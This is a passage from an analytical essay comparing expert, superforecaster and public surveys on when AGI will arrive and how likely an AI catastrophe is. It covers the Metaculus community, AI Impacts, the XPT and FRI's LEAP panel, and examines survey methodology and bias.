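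Metaculus users are a useful contrast because anyone can join the site. As of February 2026, they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 their median was 50 years away. It has since moved much closer, although it moved back by about two years in the year before February 2026. 80,000 Hours suspects that people who answer this question are unusually interested in AI. If so, their interest has not led them to forecast unusually high risk. Their 2022 forecast of an AI catastrophe was closer to the XPT superforecasters' than to the AI experts', so a group that expects AGI early doesn't have to expect a high risk from it.

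### Thousands of machine-learning researchers

Unlike FRI, AI Impacts recruits experts by emailing people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues and asking them to fill in a survey. Respondents do not need a special interest in existential risk, and they do not spend months in debate. AI Impacts has run four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but did not publish the results of the fourth until September 2026.

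Its main question about dates concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the date in the 2022 survey (2060), which had barely changed from 2016 (2061). The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the date moved to 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

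To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, whereas FRI's medians are the middle respondent's answers.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents to give a year for each of a set of probabilities, and their 50% date was 17 years away. It asked the other half to give a probability for each of a set of years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. This 17-year difference from wording alone is larger than the 14-year gap between the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. When asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents gave a date of 2116. In the latest survey that date was 2098, still 56 years after the date for HLMI, and the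 researchers who ran the surveys do not know why the two are so far apart.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, overlapping with the XPT. Machine-learning authors in the survey expected HLMI in 2060, while the XPT's AI experts expected advanced AI in 2046. HLMI is a much higher standard than FRI's four tests, so the same person could have given both dates, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean that FRI recruited experts with unusually early forecasts.

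The results on risk count against the idea that worry is mainly confined to EA. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers recruited from six leading publication venues for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power. Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and an average of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These researchers presumably have far fewer ties to EA than the XPT's experts did, yet their median was more than three times the AI experts' 3% for extinction.

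But AI Impacts counted permanent loss of power as well as extinction, and the general version of its question had no end date. A researcher who thinks there is a 9% chance that people will permanently lose power but survive, and a 1% chance that they will die out, would answer 10% to AI Impacts and 1% to FRI. The surveys therefore show that serious worry about AI is common outside EA, but not that most machine-learning researchers would agree with the XPT's experts about extinction.

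The median on the general question had been 5% in 2023, but its doubling to 10% probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half choose 10% or above. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents had already answered at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording, so a fairly modest shift could have raised the median to 10%.

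Non-response is a bigger problem. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for the latest survey and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 responses left to analyse. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be below 10%, but they would still make up about 34% of the researchers invited, compared with 51% of respondents.

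Other biases could push the results either way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The people running the AI Impacts survey think it includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. Including more of them might well have produced earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those at the leading companies, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

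A researcher can see a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about disinformation now. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

Surveys of thousands of people also get less careful answers. 80,000 Hours notes that the researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but that it may have done so in 2023. The founder who ran Samotsvety's survey gives little weight to such surveys because most AI researchers don't see long-range forecasting as part of their job. The XPT's participants spent much longer on their forecasts but were a much narrower group.

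### How LEAP chose its panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) lies somewhere between the two. It puts regular surveys to the same panel over three years, with questions about science, robotics, the economy and security as well as catastrophe. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the make-up of those who responded in August and September 2025:

| Group | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research staff at policy think tanks | 97 |
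| Computer scientists | 63 |
| Economists | 60 |
| AI industry professionals | 57 |
| All experts | 277 |
| Superforecasters | 58 |
| Members of the public | 1,022 |

LEAP's expert sample is more than three times the size of the XPT's, and FRI recruited everyone in it to forecast AI, not existential risk in general. LEAP probably attracts a broader range of people, since someone who finds existential risk silly might still agree to forecast how AI will affect medicine or employment. It is hard to say how much broader, because occupation is only a rough guide to community, and the think-tank staff, who make up 35% of the experts, could easily include many people with ties to EA.

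LEAP has also had trouble with questions that nobody can settle objectively. In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ, because someone almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed this out in comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, and FRI corrected both the post and the report.

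### Dates in the 2026 survey

By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than its experts did. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked both groups how likely it was that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both groups. The median year, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

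Those years assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, they reach even odds when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Their conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between these points crosses 62.5% in about 2057. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that experts expect AGI by 2050.

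The definition was also much more demanding than the XPT's. One commercially available system would have to outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of economically important tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI could pass FRI's four tests from 2022 long before meeting this standard. The difference between 2047 and the XPT superforecasters' 2060 is therefore not meaningful, but an earlier date for a harder standard does suggest that superforecasters have come to expect advanced AI sooner.

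Comparisons between groups within LEAP are more reliable, because everyone answers the same question at the same time. The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on METR's software benchmark, which measures how often AI completes tasks that would take a skilled person a given amount of time. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

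Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. They forecast that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would be about three and a half hours long. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The best evidence that individual superforecasters have changed their minds comes from a question FRI asked twice. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 ("technology of the century"), and the rise of humans is at 10. Panellists gave the chance that AI would reach each level by 2040. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

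| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the difference between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The same people answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the narrowing. The most common level among superforecasters also rose from 7 to 8. Still, about 74% of experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

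### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

Agreement about dates has only partly extended to risk. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked the panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, which it defined essentially as it had in the XPT. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives both groups' medians. They compare with the XPT's as follows:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | XPT superforecasters (2022) | XPT AI experts (2022) | Ratio | LEAP superforecasters (2026) | LEAP experts (2026) | Ratio |
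|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 0.88% | 2% | 2.3 |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 was still about twice the superforecasters', compared with nearly six times in the XPT. The gap fell from about ten percentage points to under three, almost entirely because the experts' estimate was lower. The superforecasters' median hardly changed.

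For 2030 the pattern is reversed. The superforecasters' estimate rose tenfold even though only about half as much time remained, while the experts' estimate stayed nearly the same. Superforecasters now seem to think an early disaster is more likely, but not that the century is much more dangerous overall.

Superforecasters also think a smaller AI disaster is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports each group's estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, higher than the median expert's 62% and twice the public's 35%. Dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by 2050 by these numbers gives a rough chance of catastrophe if a smaller disaster occurs, about 1.3% for the superforecasters and 3.2% for the experts. The two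 groups therefore disagree mostly about whether harm from AI could grow large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people. Some forecasters wrote that they expected earlier disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards before that happened.

FRI also asked panellists to assume different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI remained only a capable assistant, and 10% if it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks. According to Insider.gr, assuming rapid progress roughly doubled both groups' estimates, which would put the superforecasters near 5%, still about half the experts' figure.

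These questions covered catastrophe only, so they leave open whether the groups have also come closer on extinction.

### Whether superforecasters learned or the experts changed

The newer results may mean that superforecasters have learned from AI's progress. Their forecasts on several benchmarks had been further off than the AI experts' forecasts, so they had more to correct. This reading fits well with their larger shift on Silver's scale and their willingness to give earlier dates than the experts.

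It does not explain the smaller gap in risk by 2100. The superforecasters' answers in the XPT's closing survey implied a 1% risk of extinction by 2100 with AGI by 2070 and about 0.11% without it. LEAP's superforecasters probably put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 60%, up from 13% in that survey, judging from their 80% for arrival this century and a median year slightly earlier than the experts'. Putting 60% into the older figures gives

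0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%,

nearly three times the 0.225% that the same people had given without any assumption about AGI. If their estimate of catastrophe had risen in proportion, it would now be about 6%, but LEAP's superforecasters gave 2.4%.

LEAP's definition of AGI is probably part of the explanation, since it only requires AI to do non-physical work, which is less threatening than AI that can replace all human labour. LEAP's superforecasters may also be different people from the XPT's. Or perhaps superforecasters now expect powerful AI sooner but worry less about what it will do, because they have used capable AI for several years without a catastrophe. Expecting AGI sooner has not led them to share the XPT experts' view of its dangers.

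The other explanation is that FRI now surveys a different kind of expert. This fits the risk figures better, because most of the change was in the expert median. If experts everywhere had become less worried since 2022, the AI Impacts surveys should also have found a decline, but their median rose between 2023 and 2024. However, the XPT's 12% came from only 30 AI experts, and LEAP's 5% came from a panel that includes economists and policy researchers, who may be less worried than AI specialists for reasons unrelated to EA.

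The AI Impacts results also make it harder to attribute the XPT's entire gap to EA. People who work on AI may be more worried than economists, regardless of any ties to EA. FRI could test this by comparing LEAP's computer scientists with its economists on the catastrophe question, and by asking all its panellists about their ties to EA, as it did in the XPT.
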